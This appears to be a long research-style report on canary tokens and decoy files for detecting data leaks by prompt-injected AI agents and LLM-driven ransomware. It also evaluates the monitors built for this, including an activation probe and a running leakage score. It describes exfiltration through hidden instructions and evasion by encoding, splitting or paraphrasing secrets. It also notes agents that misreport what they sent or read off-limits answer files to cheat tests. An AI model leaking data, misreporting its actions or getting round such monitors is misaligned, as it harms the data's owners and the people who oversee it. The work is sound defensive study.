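To block a leak, the software has to find the canary before the tool runs or the request leaves. grith does this by giving every tool call a risk score and denying those above 8.0. A canary scores 9.5, so grith denies the call without asking anyone. Searching past logs or receiving a callback can only produce an alert. Zeltser says alerts for the decoy Amazon keys from Thinkst's Canarytokens service arrive 2 to 30 minutes after the thief acts. Malware of the kind GitGuardian describes would have finished testing the key long before the alert.

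A false positive does more harm when the software blocks a request than when it only raises an alert. A needless alert takes some of the officer's time, but blocking an agent that was sending the haulage firm its own contract stops the work. Blocking also limits what she can learn, because she can't find out whether the server at the other end would have answered. For the contracts folder, it would make sense to block requests to unknown servers and only raise an alert for known ones that are missing from the register.

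Blocking a request should also trigger an alert, because the agent may try another way. grith has no separate alert for canaries, so its user has to find the denial in the audit record. These vendor pages show how the products are designed but not how many leaks they catch. GitGuardian, for instance, bases its claim of a "near-zero false-positive rate" on the argument that nobody has a reason to use a decoy key, and gives no count of alarms to support it.

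### Canaries as a way to score tests

Red teams, who attack a system with its owner's permission, use canaries to check whether an attack on an agent has worked. An agent may claim to have sent a password when it hasn't, or send one and not mention it, so its answer is unreliable evidence of what it sent. A canary such as a fake password that opens nothing lets the testers count actual transfers without risking a real secret.

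*CARI* normally repeats each attack 15 times against each model and reports the share of successes. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 82% even if all 15 succeed.

Dreadnode's *Honeytoken Probing (RCE & Data Exfil)* describes a commercial version for testers who have only an agent's web address and an access key. They put a labelled canary into their conversation with the agent and watch for it in the agent's answer, in its tool calls and at a collecting server. Or the customer plants a decoy among its own files and gives the testers only a hash of it, so they can recognise the string without holding it. Each canary has an expiry date, and the software keeps a test open while any canary is live. But Dreadnode's scorer gives the same full mark whether the canary appears in the answer or at the collecting server, so an agent that quoted the canary while refusing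 to send it could score the same as one that sent it.

The browser tests in *Domain-Conditioned Safety* measure attempts to exfiltrate data. Their detector checks what the agent types and which addresses it opens, and the planted addresses end in ".test", a reserved ending that leads to no real website. To detect cheating, *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends hiding canaries in parts of a test environment that an honest agent has no reason to read, such as the answer files. If the agent repeats one, it has been somewhere off limits and its score is invalid, whether or not anything left the sandbox.

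Niu and colleagues search nine places for their canaries, including outgoing messages, the agent's memory and the log file. They weight each secret, so that a database password counts for more than a chat login, and calculate a score by subtracting the weights of the leaked secrets from 1. This score can differ greatly from the attack success rate. In their 146 tasks on credentials crossing a boundary, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw succeeded only 8.2% of the time, but the agent's average score was 0.67, meaning that on average a third of the secrets by weight had appeared somewhere they should not have. Some of those places, like the log file, were inside the test container, as were the simulated Google services that received the agent's emails and uploads.

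## How many canaries are needed, and how real must they look?

A canary reveals a theft only if the thief takes the text that contains it. A company that marks every document can count on this, but one that relies on decoys needs the thief to take a fake. The chance of that depends on how many fakes there are and whether the thief can recognise them.

### Two real passwords and eight fakes

Chauhan and Revankar, in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, work out the odds for credentials in an agent's context window. Suppose the window holds m real credentials and k decoys, and a thief who cannot tell them apart picks one at random. Of the m + k strings, k are fake, so he picks a fake with probability k/(m + k). If the detector misses a leaked fake with probability b, it catches one with probability 1 − b. The chance of an alarm is therefore

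P(alarm) = k/(m + k) × (1 − b)

With two real credentials, eight decoys and a miss rate of 1%, a thief who takes one credential at random sets off an alarm with probability 8/10 × 0.99, or about 0.79. When no alarm goes off, the thief has nearly always taken a real credential.

A thief who leaks one string from a set of two real passwords and eight decoys gives the detector only one chance to catch him. Adding decoys makes that string more likely to be fake, but each one helps less than the last. Going from two decoys to eight raises the probability of catching him from 0.50 to 0.79, while reaching 0.90 takes twenty. A thief who takes all ten strings will almost certainly set off the alarm, but he will also have both real passwords.

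The formula assumes that the thief chooses blindly. If a comment beside one password reads "live invoicing database", he takes that one, and the chance of an alarm is zero however many decoys the company has planted. If a weaker clue lets him rule out six of the eight decoys, he chooses among two real passwords and two decoys, and the chance of an alarm falls to about 0.50. Chauhan and Revankar call the formula a modelling assumption, "not a security theorem".

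Such clues are hard to avoid, because an agent that handles its own passwords needs information about which one opens which system. If the real passwords stay in a separate store, as in Chauhan and Revankar's prototype, m is 0 and the formula gives 0.99 with a single decoy. Keeping real passwords out of the context window therefore helps more than adding decoys to it.

### Twenty decoys among a thousand files

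The same reasoning extends to documents, except that a thief often takes many at once. If d of a company's N files are decoys and he takes s files at random, the probability that he takes at least one decoy is

P = 1 − C(N − d, s) / C(N, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s files from n. With 20 decoys among 1,000 files, a random sweep of 50 files includes a decoy about 64% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take about 57 decoys. A thief who takes one random file gets a decoy only 2% of the time, and one who wants a particular genuine contract never does. These figures are upper limits on detection, because the decoy's string also has to survive the journey and pass an observation point.

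Real thieves don't choose files at random, which can help the defender. In *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection*, Ben Salem (2012) studied people who posed as a computer's owner and searched it for valuable information. She tested 40, 30, 20 and 10 decoy files and concluded that well-placed decoys reveal every such intruder within ten minutes. Intruders who don't know the file system have to look around, so they open many files.

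Making canaries tempting can also improve the odds of detection. *WiP* (2024), a paper on layered deception, recounts an experiment by Shabtai and colleagues in which students played bankers approving loans and could earn a larger commission by improperly sending a customer to a private lender. The researchers made 20% of the applications fake and designed them to promise large commissions. These fakes led to the detection of every loan the students diverted. A single random choice from the list would hit a fake only 20% of the time, so the high detection rate was largely due to the temptation, and probably also to repeated cheating.

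An AI agent may search much less widely than Ben Salem's intruders. If it follows hidden instructions to find the haulage contract, it can search for the firm's name and send only that file, and decoys elsewhere in the folder won't detect the theft.

Putting a canary in every genuine document covers this case. If all 1,000 files are genuine and marked, the theft of any one of them can raise an alarm, whether the thief chose it deliberately or at random. The security officer can also use the canaries to identify the stolen files. If the thief takes 50 marked files, the officer can get 50 matches, one for each file. If he instead takes 50 files from the folder with 20 decoys, they will include one decoy on average, and the officer will have to guess which other files he took.

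Marking real documents causes more false alarms than planting decoys. Suppose that 1,000 documents are marked, and that each month employees and their agents send 1% of them to legitimate places that are missing from the register. That would cause ten false alarms a month, while 20 decoys would cause hardly any. It would make sense to mark the documents that a thief is most likely to look for by name, and to use decoys to detect broad sweeps of the rest.

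A company could instead add so many fakes that a thief who takes even one document would probably get a fake. *Reversing the asymmetry in data exfiltration* (2018) proposes surrounding each genuine document with fake versions. With nine fakes for each genuine document, a thief who picks blindly gets a fake 90% of the time. The defender can also make the collection too large to steal whole, so the thief has to sort through it on the company's own system, where the company may detect him. According to the paper, this takes some computation and storage. But the system must show the real document to a user who is working on it, and a hijacked agent with that user's access would probably see the real one too.

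### More decoys, more innocent contact

Extra decoys also make honest employees more likely to touch one by accident. In *When Suspicion Adds Up*, Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues (2026) model a system that flags an employee who touches decoys a set number of times within a fixed period. When the threshold is two, each person first touches any given decoy at rate λ and touches the same decoy again at rate λ′. With n decoys, the first contact comes at rate nλ and the second at rate (n − 1)λ + λ′. Adding decoys therefore speeds up both contacts, for both honest and dishonest employees.

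In one example with four decoys over two weeks, the system has a 17% chance of wrongly flagging an honest employee who touches each decoy an average of 0.1 times a week. That chance rises to 42% at 0.2 times a week. The system has a 96% chance of catching a dishonest employee who touches each decoy an average of 0.5 times a week.

Raising the threshold from two contacts to three reduces false accusations if nothing else changes, but it also lets more thieves through. The company may then need more decoys to catch the same share of thieves, which can cancel the benefit. In one comparison, Mehrani and colleagues chose the number of decoys and the period so that the system would catch 99% of dishonest employees. The system then flagged honest employees 14% of the time with a threshold of two and 22% with a threshold of three.

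The model's rates are illustrative and do not come from measurements in a company. The model also assumes that dishonest employees touch decoys at least as often as honest ones. The opposite can be true of agents, because an honest agent may open every decoy and a hijacked one may open only a single file.

Ben Salem cut the false positive rate from 1.12% to 0.77% by combining decoys with a model of how each user normally searches their own files. When her software detected unusual searching, it checked whether the person had also opened a decoy. An agent's tool calls could perhaps provide a similar signal to combine with canaries, but an agent that searches differently for every task would be harder to profile.

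### Generating credentials that look real

All these calculations assume that the thief can't recognise a decoy. Passwords and keys made from a template may have the wrong length, a telltale beginning, or characters that are more random than usual. DP-HONEY, the generator in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, is designed to avoid these flaws by learning from real credentials. For each format, it counts how often each pair of adjacent characters occurs, then builds a fake one character at a time from those frequencies. Each character depends only on the one before it, so this method can't by itself reproduce a checksum, which depends on the whole string.

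Learning from real passwords carries a risk of its own, because a fake might reveal something about the passwords it imitates. DP-HONEY therefore adds random noise to the counts, which gives it a guarantee called differential privacy. Let D and D′ be two collections of credentials that differ in one entry, and let M be the process that turns a collection into a noisy table of counts. For any set S of possible tables,

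P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

With ε = 0.1, for example, adding or removing one password changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. Someone who obtained the table, or fakes made from it, could therefore learn little about whether a particular password was in the collection.

The guarantee does not make the fakes look real, because pure noise would satisfy it perfectly. Chauhan and Revankar acknowledge this and list five separate tests of realism, including a small neural network trained to tell fakes from real credentials. But they publish no scores for these tests, so it is hard to know how well the fakes would fool a careful thief.

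Chauhan and Revankar's results concern the detector. An exact search for a canary needs no threshold, but a search that accepts near matches needs one to define how close a match must be. They set this threshold by conformal calibration, which means scoring a sample of ordinary outputs for suspiciousness and choosing a threshold that only a chosen share would exceed. With 999 samples and a target of 1%, the threshold would be the 990th lowest score. A new ordinary output then exceeds it at most 1% of the time, if new outputs resemble the samples. A new tool, or an attacker who changes what the agent writes, can break that condition.

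On a small set of scenarios, calibration raised coverage from 0.984 to 0.998, where the target was 0.99. Coverage normally means the share of ordinary outputs that stay below the threshold. The detector caught a single leaked canary 99% of the time with or without calibration, so the benefit of calibration was that nobody had to tune the threshold by hand. At a coverage of 0.998, 200 runs a day on the contracts folder would still cause about nine false alarms in 22 working days.

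Weinberg argues that context matters more than the characters in the key. His generator, PHANTOM, takes details from a profile of the organisation, such as its web domain, service names and database addresses, and puts them in the files around the fake secrets. A template might use example.com where PHANTOM uses the organisation's own domain.

Weinberg compared 32 PHANTOM decoys with 32 made from templates, using three simulated scanners that look for fakes. The scanners flagged PHANTOM's decoys with an average probability of 13%, against 39% for the templates. But one scanner checks for nine generic phrases that PHANTOM avoids, and another looks for the company-specific terms that it inserts, so the test partly measures whether PHANTOM follows its own rules. He also reports that human acceptance rose from 6.2% to 100%, but no people took part, and he calculated those figures with a formula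 based mainly on the same company-specific terms.

PHANTOM also seems to get the length of Amazon key identifiers wrong. It writes them as "AKIA" followed by 17 characters, and the format test also expects 17, but the Amazon-issued key shown in *Publishing fake AWS API keys on my site*, a personal blog post, has 16. A thief could discard PHANTOM's keys by counting characters, whatever company names surround them. A key issued by Amazon automatically has the right format, and the defender needs one anyway for its use to trigger an alarm at Amazon.

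### Decoys written by language models

Language models can also write the text around a secret. In *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!*, Reti, Becker and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemini produce seven kinds of bait, including invoices, log files and honeywords, the false passwords stored beside a real one. For the main honeyword test, they gave GPT-3.5 details such as the names and birth dates of 1,000 users from a leaked database, then mixed 19 of its invented passwords with each user's real one.

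A guessing program trained on a million leaked passwords found about 140 of the 1,000 real passwords before it reached a limit of 500 failed logins. The paper compares this 14% with an ideal of 5%, the chance of picking the right password out of twenty with one blind guess. But the paper also estimates that blind guessing under the same limits would find only about 27 of the 1,000, so the program did about five times better than chance. The paper's remark that ChatGPT comes close to a perfect solution is therefore too generous.

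The invented passwords still fooled the attacking program more often than earlier ones did. In a smaller version of the attack, the program succeeded 15.15% of the time, compared with 29% to 33% against passwords made with Juels and Rivest's methods, though Reti and colleagues caution that the tests differed in scale. When the program had one attempt to choose between a real password and an invented one, it picked the real one 56% of the time, so the chance of an alarm was 44%, compared with 50% for a perfect fake.

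These models are old, and current ones may not share their failures. Some refused to invent personal data, and GPT-4 and Gemini would not produce a fake user database. Reti and colleagues also warn that models repeat themselves, so a thief who has seen enough of their decoys might learn the pattern. For the same reason, a company should generate the canary itself with a random number generator and use the model only for the text around it. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) still lists comparing generation methods, including language models, as future work.

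There is less evidence about whole documents. *Deception for Cyber Defence* (2022) distinguishes realism from enticement, which is how well a fake attracts an intruder, and notes that few researchers had studied the realism of whole documents. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) reports that cloud folders with plausible contents drew much more attention than obviously fake ones, but gives no figures.

Making a decoy more tempting can also make it easier to spot. *AnonTokens* (2019) proposes planting fake records in anonymised data to trace anyone who tries to identify the people in it. Fake records that look unusually easy to identify attract these attempts, but they also stand out statistically. A fake haulage contract at ten times the normal price would have the same problem.

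### Where to put them and when to change them

A thief can recognise a ready-made decoy even if its text is convincing. Zeltser writes in *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* that researchers have catalogued recognisable features of the tokens that Thinkst hosts, and recommends that companies facing skilled attackers host their own. For instance, a thief may know the address of the alert service that a planted link points to. The haulage reference calls no server and looks like any other contract number, as long as the other contracts have similar ones.

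Recognizing canaries doesn't always help an attacker. Bourke and Grzelak (2018), in *Breach detection at scale with AWS honey tokens*, say that attackers who learn that a network contains fake credentials become nervous and may leave the genuine ones alone. This observation comes from practice with human attackers, without figures, and may not hold for AI attackers.

A decoy should be somewhere an intruder will look but employees rarely go. Zeltser suggests a backup file of old credentials, or a fake entry in the list of outside tools that an agent may connect to. The owner disables that entry so that their own agent doesn't use it, but an intruder who reads the list may try it. For documents, *Deception for Cyber Defence* recommends text on the same subjects as the real files, so that a fake turns up in an intruder's search results. AI agents that search by subject should also find the fake,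 including the company's own agents.

A canary key in a public place is a poor leak detector, because its alerts show only that strangers are scanning the web. *Publishing fake AWS API keys on my site* describes putting a key in a website file that automated scanners commonly look for. The first alert came after about two minutes, and there were about ten within an hour.

Decoys also become less effective over time. *Making Honey Files Sweeter* (2021) found that newer ransomware (malware that encrypts files and demands payment) had several ways of avoiding traditional decoy files. The paper proposes a file system that keeps changing the decoys' contents and dates.

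Decoy credentials can be replaced on a schedule. According to Tracebit's *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials*, an AWS account can have at most 10,000 active long-term keys but an effectively unlimited number of temporary ones. Temporary keys last up to 36 hours, so Tracebit has to replace its decoys at least that often. Tracebit sells such decoys, but a company with many machines would reach the limit on long-term keys whichever supplier it used.

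After the officer changes the haulage contract's reference, she has to keep searching for the old one, because any copy stolen before the change still contains it. If she changes the reference every month and records the dates, she can also use a match to estimate when the text was copied.

The more convincing a decoy document is, the more it can distort legitimate work. If 20 of 1,000 contracts are fake and their prices are twice the normal level, an agent that averages all of them will report a figure 2% too high. With nine fakes for every genuine contract, the summary would mostly describe fake contracts. Removing the decoys before the agent reads the folder would prevent this, but it would also remove them for a hijacked agent. A fake password in a backup file causes less trouble, because an agent can read it without getting the prices wrong.

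## What happens when the leaked text is changed on the way out?

A search for HX-7Q2M-94TD-KW3P may find nothing if the text changes between the folder and the observation point. Such a change is often not an attempt to hide anything.

### How a string gets lost

Encoding writes the same text in a different alphabet, as the GitLab Duo attack did with base64. The reference is still there in full, and a defender who decodes the text before searching will find it. But the defender has to anticipate the encoding, and a rule that decodes only one layer misses text that was encoded twice.

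The reference can also leave in pieces, spread over several requests or answers. Searching for shorter pieces works poorly because short strings turn up by chance. A four-character piece of the haulage reference has 36^4 possible values, about 1.7 million, so a search of a trillion strings would produce around 600,000 accidental matches.

Paraphrases and summaries are worse for the defender, since they may leave out the reference entirely. Translation falls in between. A reference number may well survive it, because there is nothing to translate, but the distinctive wording of a canary trap will not.

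Agents also rewrite text in their routine work, and a summary that leaves out the footer defeats the search as completely as a deliberate disguise. Chocron and colleagues list other ordinary steps that destroy an exact match: speech recognition mistranscribes a code, a browsing agent strips a page down before reading it, and a long-running agent replaces old messages with shorter paraphrases to save space in its context window. A long-running agent might read the haulage contract and later hold only its own notes, with the prices but not the footer. If hidden instructions then made it send out everything it had, the canary would not be in the request.

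How often a string survives depends partly on where it is. Chocron and colleagues planted strings in web pages and processed the pages as agents do before the model reads them. Rule-based programs kept nearly all the visible strings for which the paper shows results. Fewer survived when a language model extracted the content, but each kind still got through more than 60% of the time. These were the best 8 of 30 kinds of string, so the average may be lower.

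In another test, an agent attempted 15 web-hacking exercises while a second model cleaned each page before the agent saw it. The second model was told to remove tracking identifiers and keep everything functional. Canaries in filenames reached the agent 90% of the time and canaries written as visible reference numbers 87% of the time, but canaries in the page's metadata only 24% of the time. The cleaning also damaged the pages, and the agent's success rate fell from 46% to 27%. When the second model was told to look for canaries, the success rate fell to 9%, but 70% of the visible reference numbers still reached the agent.

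A reference that looks like working data in the body of a contract should therefore outlast one in the file's properties. But these figures only describe text going into a model. The tests did not measure how often the model repeats the string in its output, which is what a leak detector depends on.

### 30% of attacks and 99% of leaked canaries

Chauhan and Revankar's *Caught in the Act(ivation)* provides the best direct evidence on how canary searches perform against attacks. They planted fake credentials in the context window and compared several detectors on single-turn attacks, in which the attacker gets one message and one answer. The attacks came from four public collections of prompt injections (TensorTrust, InjecAgent, BIPIA and AgentDojo). They measured false positives on 1,000 harmless prompts, some of which asked for legitimate tool use.

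| Detector | Attacks detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Search for canaries in the answer | 30% | 0% |
| Filter on incoming text | 60% | 15% |
| Canary search and incoming filter together | 82% | 15% |
| Activation probe alone | 88% | 1.5% |
| Whole system without the probe | 71% | 0.8% |
| Whole system | 94% | 1.8% |

The canary search detected the fewest attacks, 30%, but it added to what the incoming filter caught. If the combination raises an alarm whenever either part does, the filter had missed most of the attacks that the canary search detected, equal to 22% of all attacks. The canary search was also the only detector with no false positives, though zero in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. On a contracts folder that agents open 200 times a day, that rate would cause 13 false alarms a month, compared with about 79 at the whole system's rate of 1.8%.

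The 30% is compatible with the 99% detection rate for a single leaked canary in the paper's small set of scenarios, where recall was 1.000. The 30% is a share of all attacks, while the 99% is a share of leaked canaries, because Chauhan and Revankar define the detector's miss rate as conditional on a canary having leaked. An attack may leave no plain canary in the answer because it fails, targets something other than a credential, or makes the model disguise the canary. If the detector worked as well on the public attacks as on the scenarios, only about 30% of those attacks produced a recognisable canary.

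This reading follows from the definitions, but the paper does not state it or break down the other 70%. An unknown number of the attacks in that 70% may have extracted nothing, so the figure is not a rate of missed leaks. The comparison also favours the activation probe, because flagging an attack before the model answers counts as a detection whether or not the attack would have worked.

To estimate how many leaks its canaries would catch, a company would need to know the share of successful leaks in which the string comes out intact, which neither figure provides. That share will vary with the agent's task, since an agent that copies files will preserve far more canaries than one that writes summaries.

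### Adding up small leaks

An attacker who can hold a conversation with the agent can extract a password one character at a time, so that no single answer contains the canary. To test this, Chauhan and Revankar wrote 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns each, in which four to eight turns leaked a little information. The canary baseline caught 6% of the conversations, a plain substring search caught none, and LlamaGuard, a model that judges each turn separately for safety, caught 12%.

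Their own monitor, NIMBUS, caught 90%. It keeps a running score of how much the answers have given away. After each turn, a small trained model called a critic compares the answer with the real secret and with 16 false ones, and divides its confidence among the 17. If p is the share it gives to the real secret, the score for the turn in bits is

score = log2(17 × p)

If an answer reveals nothing, the critic can do no better than chance, so p is 1/17 and the score is 0. The score is about 3.1 if the critic gives the real secret a probability of 1/2, and it reaches its maximum of about 4.1 if that probability is 1. The monitor adds up the scores and blocks the answer when the total reaches a budget, which was 10 bits in this test. Six leaking turns averaging 1.7 bits each would use up the budget.

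Because of the maximum, the monitor can't catch a sudden leak. Two turns can add at most 8.2 bits, so an attacker who gets the whole password in one answer will not reach the budget. The system relies on the canary search and the probe to catch these leaks. On average, the monitor intervened at turn nine, when some of the secret had usually leaked already. In the conversations it missed, the leaking turns came early and the conversation ended before the total reached the budget. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new conversation, unless the company carries it over.

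The 90% comes from 45 of 50 conversations, all written by the people who built the monitor. Even if real attacks resembled them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The score also tends to underestimate leakage, so a total under the budget does not prove that little has leaked. Chauhan and Revankar acknowledge this and do not present the score as a replacement for formal information-flow labels.

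In the table above, the system without the probe detected 71% of single-turn attacks, while the canary search alone detected 30%. Blocking by the running score can't explain the difference, because a single turn never reaches the budget. The calibrated search for near matches may have caught the additional attacks, along with a few false positives, but the paper doesn't give a reason.

### Reading the model before it answers

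The activation probe avoids the problem of altered text by examining the model's activations instead of its output. Activations are the numbers that each of the model's layers produces for every token as it processes a prompt. The probe reads them before the model writes anything and estimates whether the prompt is steering the model towards the credentials. An attacker who asks for the password in encoded form changes the output, but the model still has to use the password to produce that output.

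The probe's position matters because, in models of this type, a token's activations can reflect earlier tokens but not later ones. If the password comes before the attacker's instructions, the activations at the password are the same whatever the attacker asks. Chauhan and Revankar therefore probe the activations at the end of the prompt, where the model has processed both the password and the instructions.

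The researchers first recorded typical activations for 500 harmless prompts. For a new prompt, the probe measures how far the activations in each layer of the model's last quarter deviate from that baseline, allowing for how much each number normally varies. A small neural network combines these distances into one verdict. They could read the internals of four small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families.

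On one of these, Qwen-7B, the probe scored an AUROC of 0.998. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so guessing would score 0.5. Substring search scored 0.73, and the best of the other text-based methods scored 0.90. The probe also performed well on a separate set of disguised leaks, including encodings, paraphrase and fragments, none of which were in its training data.

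The probe may do worse in practice than this high score suggests. The paper reports an F1 score of 0.990 for the same test, which implies that the probe found at least 98% of the attacks. On the mixture of public attacks it found 88%, with the same false positive rate. A company's own traffic could differ from these two tests more than they differ from each other. The researchers knew where the credentials were in every prompt, and they have not tested whether a probe trained on one model works on another. A customer who uses a closed model through its provider cannot install the probe, because the provider does not expose the activations.

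The probe and the running score would be hard to apply to the haulage contract. Both rely on honest answers never needing the secret, which is true of a password. But an honest summary of the contracts has to use their contents and reveals much of them. A monitor of this kind would need to distinguish text going to the employee from text going to a stranger, and the model's activations may not show the difference.

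### Hiding the identifier in the words

An identifier in a footer is easy to leave out when copying a document's text. In *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, Raz and colleagues instead spread the identifier through the text, so that it is copied along with the words. Steganography means hiding a message in something that looks ordinary. The message here is the keyed 128-bit token or the longer signed version.

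The system has two modes. Mode A marks existing documents, such as the haulage contract, without visibly changing them. It writes the token into the text three times, using unusual space characters, invisible characters between letters, and letters from other alphabets that look like Latin ones. Marking 500 files takes less than half a second.

Mode B writes new decoy documents and encodes the token in the choice of words. An older language model, GPT-2, produces a probability for every possible next word. The encoder treats the token as a number between 0 and 1 and divides that range among the words according to their probabilities. Suppose "the" gets the first 50%, "our" the next 30% and "a" the last 20%. If the number is 0.62, the encoder picks "our", then divides the range from 0.5 to 0.8 among the words that could follow. Anyone running the same model with the same settings can retrace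 these choices and recover the number. Mode B then adds the invisible characters and the look-alike letters, so Raz and colleagues call it a hybrid. Writing 500 decoys takes about 12 minutes on a graphics processor.

The filter that looks for these marks has to try decoding every text it receives, and it will sometimes produce nonsense. On ordinary documents, the GPT-2 decoder returned a candidate in all 200 trials, but none was a valid token, so the filter rejected them all. The four decoders made 800 attempts in total without a false match. The filter can accept almost anything as a candidate because the key allows a strict final check, which a search for near matches lacks.

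Raz and colleagues sort the changes a document might undergo into four tiers. Tier 1 is everyday handling, such as copying, pasting and rewrapping lines. Tier 2 is the routine clean-up that websites and input filters perform. In Tier 3, someone who suspects hidden marks tries to strip them out. Tier 4 is rewriting by a language model. The researchers tested each configuration on 100 files and counted a success if they could recover the exact token from at least one layer.

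| Configuration | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode A (three character-level layers) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mode B (word choice and two character-level layers) | 99% | 99% | 97% | 0% |
| Mode B with unusual spaces added | 98% | 98% | 0% | 0% |

In the first two tiers, Mode A as a whole reached 100% recovery and Mode B reached 99%. Two of the character-level methods failed completely in Tier 2 when used alone, and Mode A succeeded there only because the look-alike letters survived. The claim in the paper's abstract of 100% recovery for all methods in these tiers is therefore overstated. In any one file, each layer either survived intact or was lost, so repeating the token within a layer would not have helped. Using different kinds of layer helped because each kind of clean-up destroyed some and left others.

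Adding a layer can make a canary harder to recover. When the unusual spaces were added to Mode B, its Tier 3 recovery fell from 97% to 0%. Tier 3 stripped out those spaces, which removed the gaps between words, and the GPT-2 decoder works only on the exact original text. When the same files went through the first three tiers in order, recovery was 96%, because Tier 2 had already turned the unusual spaces back into ordinary ones. A company that tested its canaries only against the full sequence would have missed this fault.

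The tests did not include cutting a document into pieces, which could leave too little text to hold a token. Each byte takes four of the unusual spaces, so the 18-byte message needs 72 and the signed version needs 280. A thief who pasted a single clause of the haulage contract into a chatbot would not copy a whole token encoded in the spaces.

### The ransomware test

Raz and colleagues also tried the system on a program modelled on Ransomware 3.0, a research prototype that uses a language model to decide each step. The program searches the victim's files, picks the valuable ones, sends their contents to the model to work out how to use them for extortion, and then encrypts them. The researchers gave it 288 files, two of them canaries, and put a proxy with the filter between the program and the model.

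Without the filter, the attack took 177 seconds and ended with encrypted files and a ransom note. With a Mode A canary, the proxy detected the upload after 63 seconds and refused all further requests. With a Mode B canary, detection took 113 seconds, mostly because the program needed more attempts at its early steps. The program encrypted nothing in either canary run.

The program sent the files' text unchanged, which is the easiest case for the canaries, and each mode was run only once. The program picked ten of the 288 files. A random choice of ten would have included at least one of the two canaries only about 7% of the time, but the program chose by filename, and the Mode B decoys had names like Crypto_Wallet_Seed_Phrase.txt. The result therefore depends as much on the decoys' filenames as on the hidden marks.

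The filter also has to run at the AI provider, or at a proxy that the company controls and the traffic passes through. A thief who uses a provider without the filter, or runs a model on his own computer, will not trigger it. Raz and colleagues leave open how providers would receive the keys and how they would notify the document's owner. Checking the character-level layers adds less than a millisecond to each request, but reading the word choices adds about 0.2 seconds and needs a graphics processor, which is a heavy load for a provider that handles every customer's traffic.

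A provider would also need to know who is allowed to send what. If a marked contract triggered the same lockdown in the provider's filter as in the test, the employee's assistant would stop working the first time it produced a legitimate summary of the folder.

No arrangement with providers solves Tier 4. Raz and colleagues argue that rewriting has drawbacks for a thief, because it takes time for every file, may garble the passwords he is looking for, and leaves signs of a model running on the victim's machine. But an agent that summarises contracts does no extra work, because rewriting them is already its task. Steganographic canaries are therefore much better at detecting a document going into a model than its contents coming out. They might reveal that somebody had uploaded the haulage contract to an unapproved chatbot, but not that the two-page summary had leaked.

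### Canaries made of meaning

If rewriting destroys every string, the defender could try marking the text's meaning instead. Chocron and colleagues call this kind of marker a semantic canary and a plain string a lexical canary. Their method for tracing a stranger's agent has to work even if a hostile owner paraphrases all the text the agent reads before that text reaches the model's provider. Such paraphrasing would remove a reference number but might preserve a habit of speech.

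A single habit, such as asking rhetorical questions, is too common to identify a conversation. The investigator therefore draws a secret combination of habits from a list, and a language model works them into the messages that the agent will read. For example, drawing five habits from a list of 30 gives 142,506 possible combinations. The provider then searches its logs with a trained classifier and reports any session that shows at least a set number of the chosen habits. For web pages, the list contains 28 kinds of page, such as a local business site or a library catalogue, and the canary is an unusual mixture of them.

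Chocron and colleagues tested two kinds of rewriting. In the first, a model rephrased everything without knowing what to look for. In the second, the model had the full list of properties and replaced any it noticed with others. The hacking exercises used the same list as the web pages.

| Setting | Properties needed | No rewriting | Rephrasing | Rewriting with the list | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
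| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Rephrasing would destroy a lexical canary, but it made little difference to detection on web pages. A page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and body text, so some of the signs survive. A short message shows a habit only once, and a rewriter who knows the list of habits can usually remove it. But in a version of the conversation test with nine habits, rewriting with the list left the attacker with messages that were twice as long and had lost more than a quarter of their names and numbers. The detection rates for web pages and hacking exercises may be somewhat too high, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and so gave the classifier more text to work with.

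This method produces too many false positives to serve as an ordinary leak alarm, because the properties it looks for are common. At one of the settings tested in the hacking exercises, the classifier found an average of 6.3 of the 28 properties in sessions that nobody had marked. An investigator can tolerate false positives because she is searching a few minutes of logs for an agent she knows exists, and somebody reviews the candidates. The contracts folder, however, has 4,400 runs a month, so a false positive rate of 1.5% would mean 66 false alarms a month, and a rate of 10.6% would mean 466.

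It is also unclear whether semantic canaries would survive a summary, because the rewriter in the web test was instructed to return the complete page at a similar length. An agent that reduces forty contracts to two pages keeps little of their style. A company also can't rewrite a signed contract to give it an unusual tone.

One part of the design could still help with summaries. Chocron and colleagues choose properties that the agent needs for its task, so that removing them damages the result. In a decoy contract, this could be an odd price, such as £48,317.62 a year, which a summary of prices would probably repeat even if it left out every reference number. A seven-digit figure has at most ten million values, so the defender would have to search for it together with the fictitious firm's name to avoid chance matches. An honest summary would also contain the figure, which is the usual drawback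 of a convincing decoy.

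## What have canaries shown about data sent to model providers?

A company can search its own proxy and its agents' tool calls for a canary, but it can't search the model provider's network, which receives the full text of the forty contracts. If an intruder copies the haulage contract from the provider's network, the string HX-7Q2M-94TD-KW3P will appear only in traffic that the security officer never sees. To detect the theft, she needs a canary with a callback, such as a link or a key.

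A request may also pass through several companies. Many developers use a router such as OpenRouter, which takes requests through one interface and forwards them to hosts, the companies that run the models. Resellers may also operate between the router and the host. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) describes an underground service that offers Anthropic's models for 5–15% of the official price. Okta, the identity-security firm that investigated it, points out that such a service has access to the full text of every prompt because it has to forward them.

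An agent can send a model provider a lot of data in a single prompt. Security Arsenal describes a researcher who put a fake model server on the internet. Strangers added it to directories of free models, and somebody's coding agent then connected to it. The request contained the conversation so far, a listing of the developer's files, and the full list of tools the agent could run on the developer's machine.

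### Two million prompts with bait

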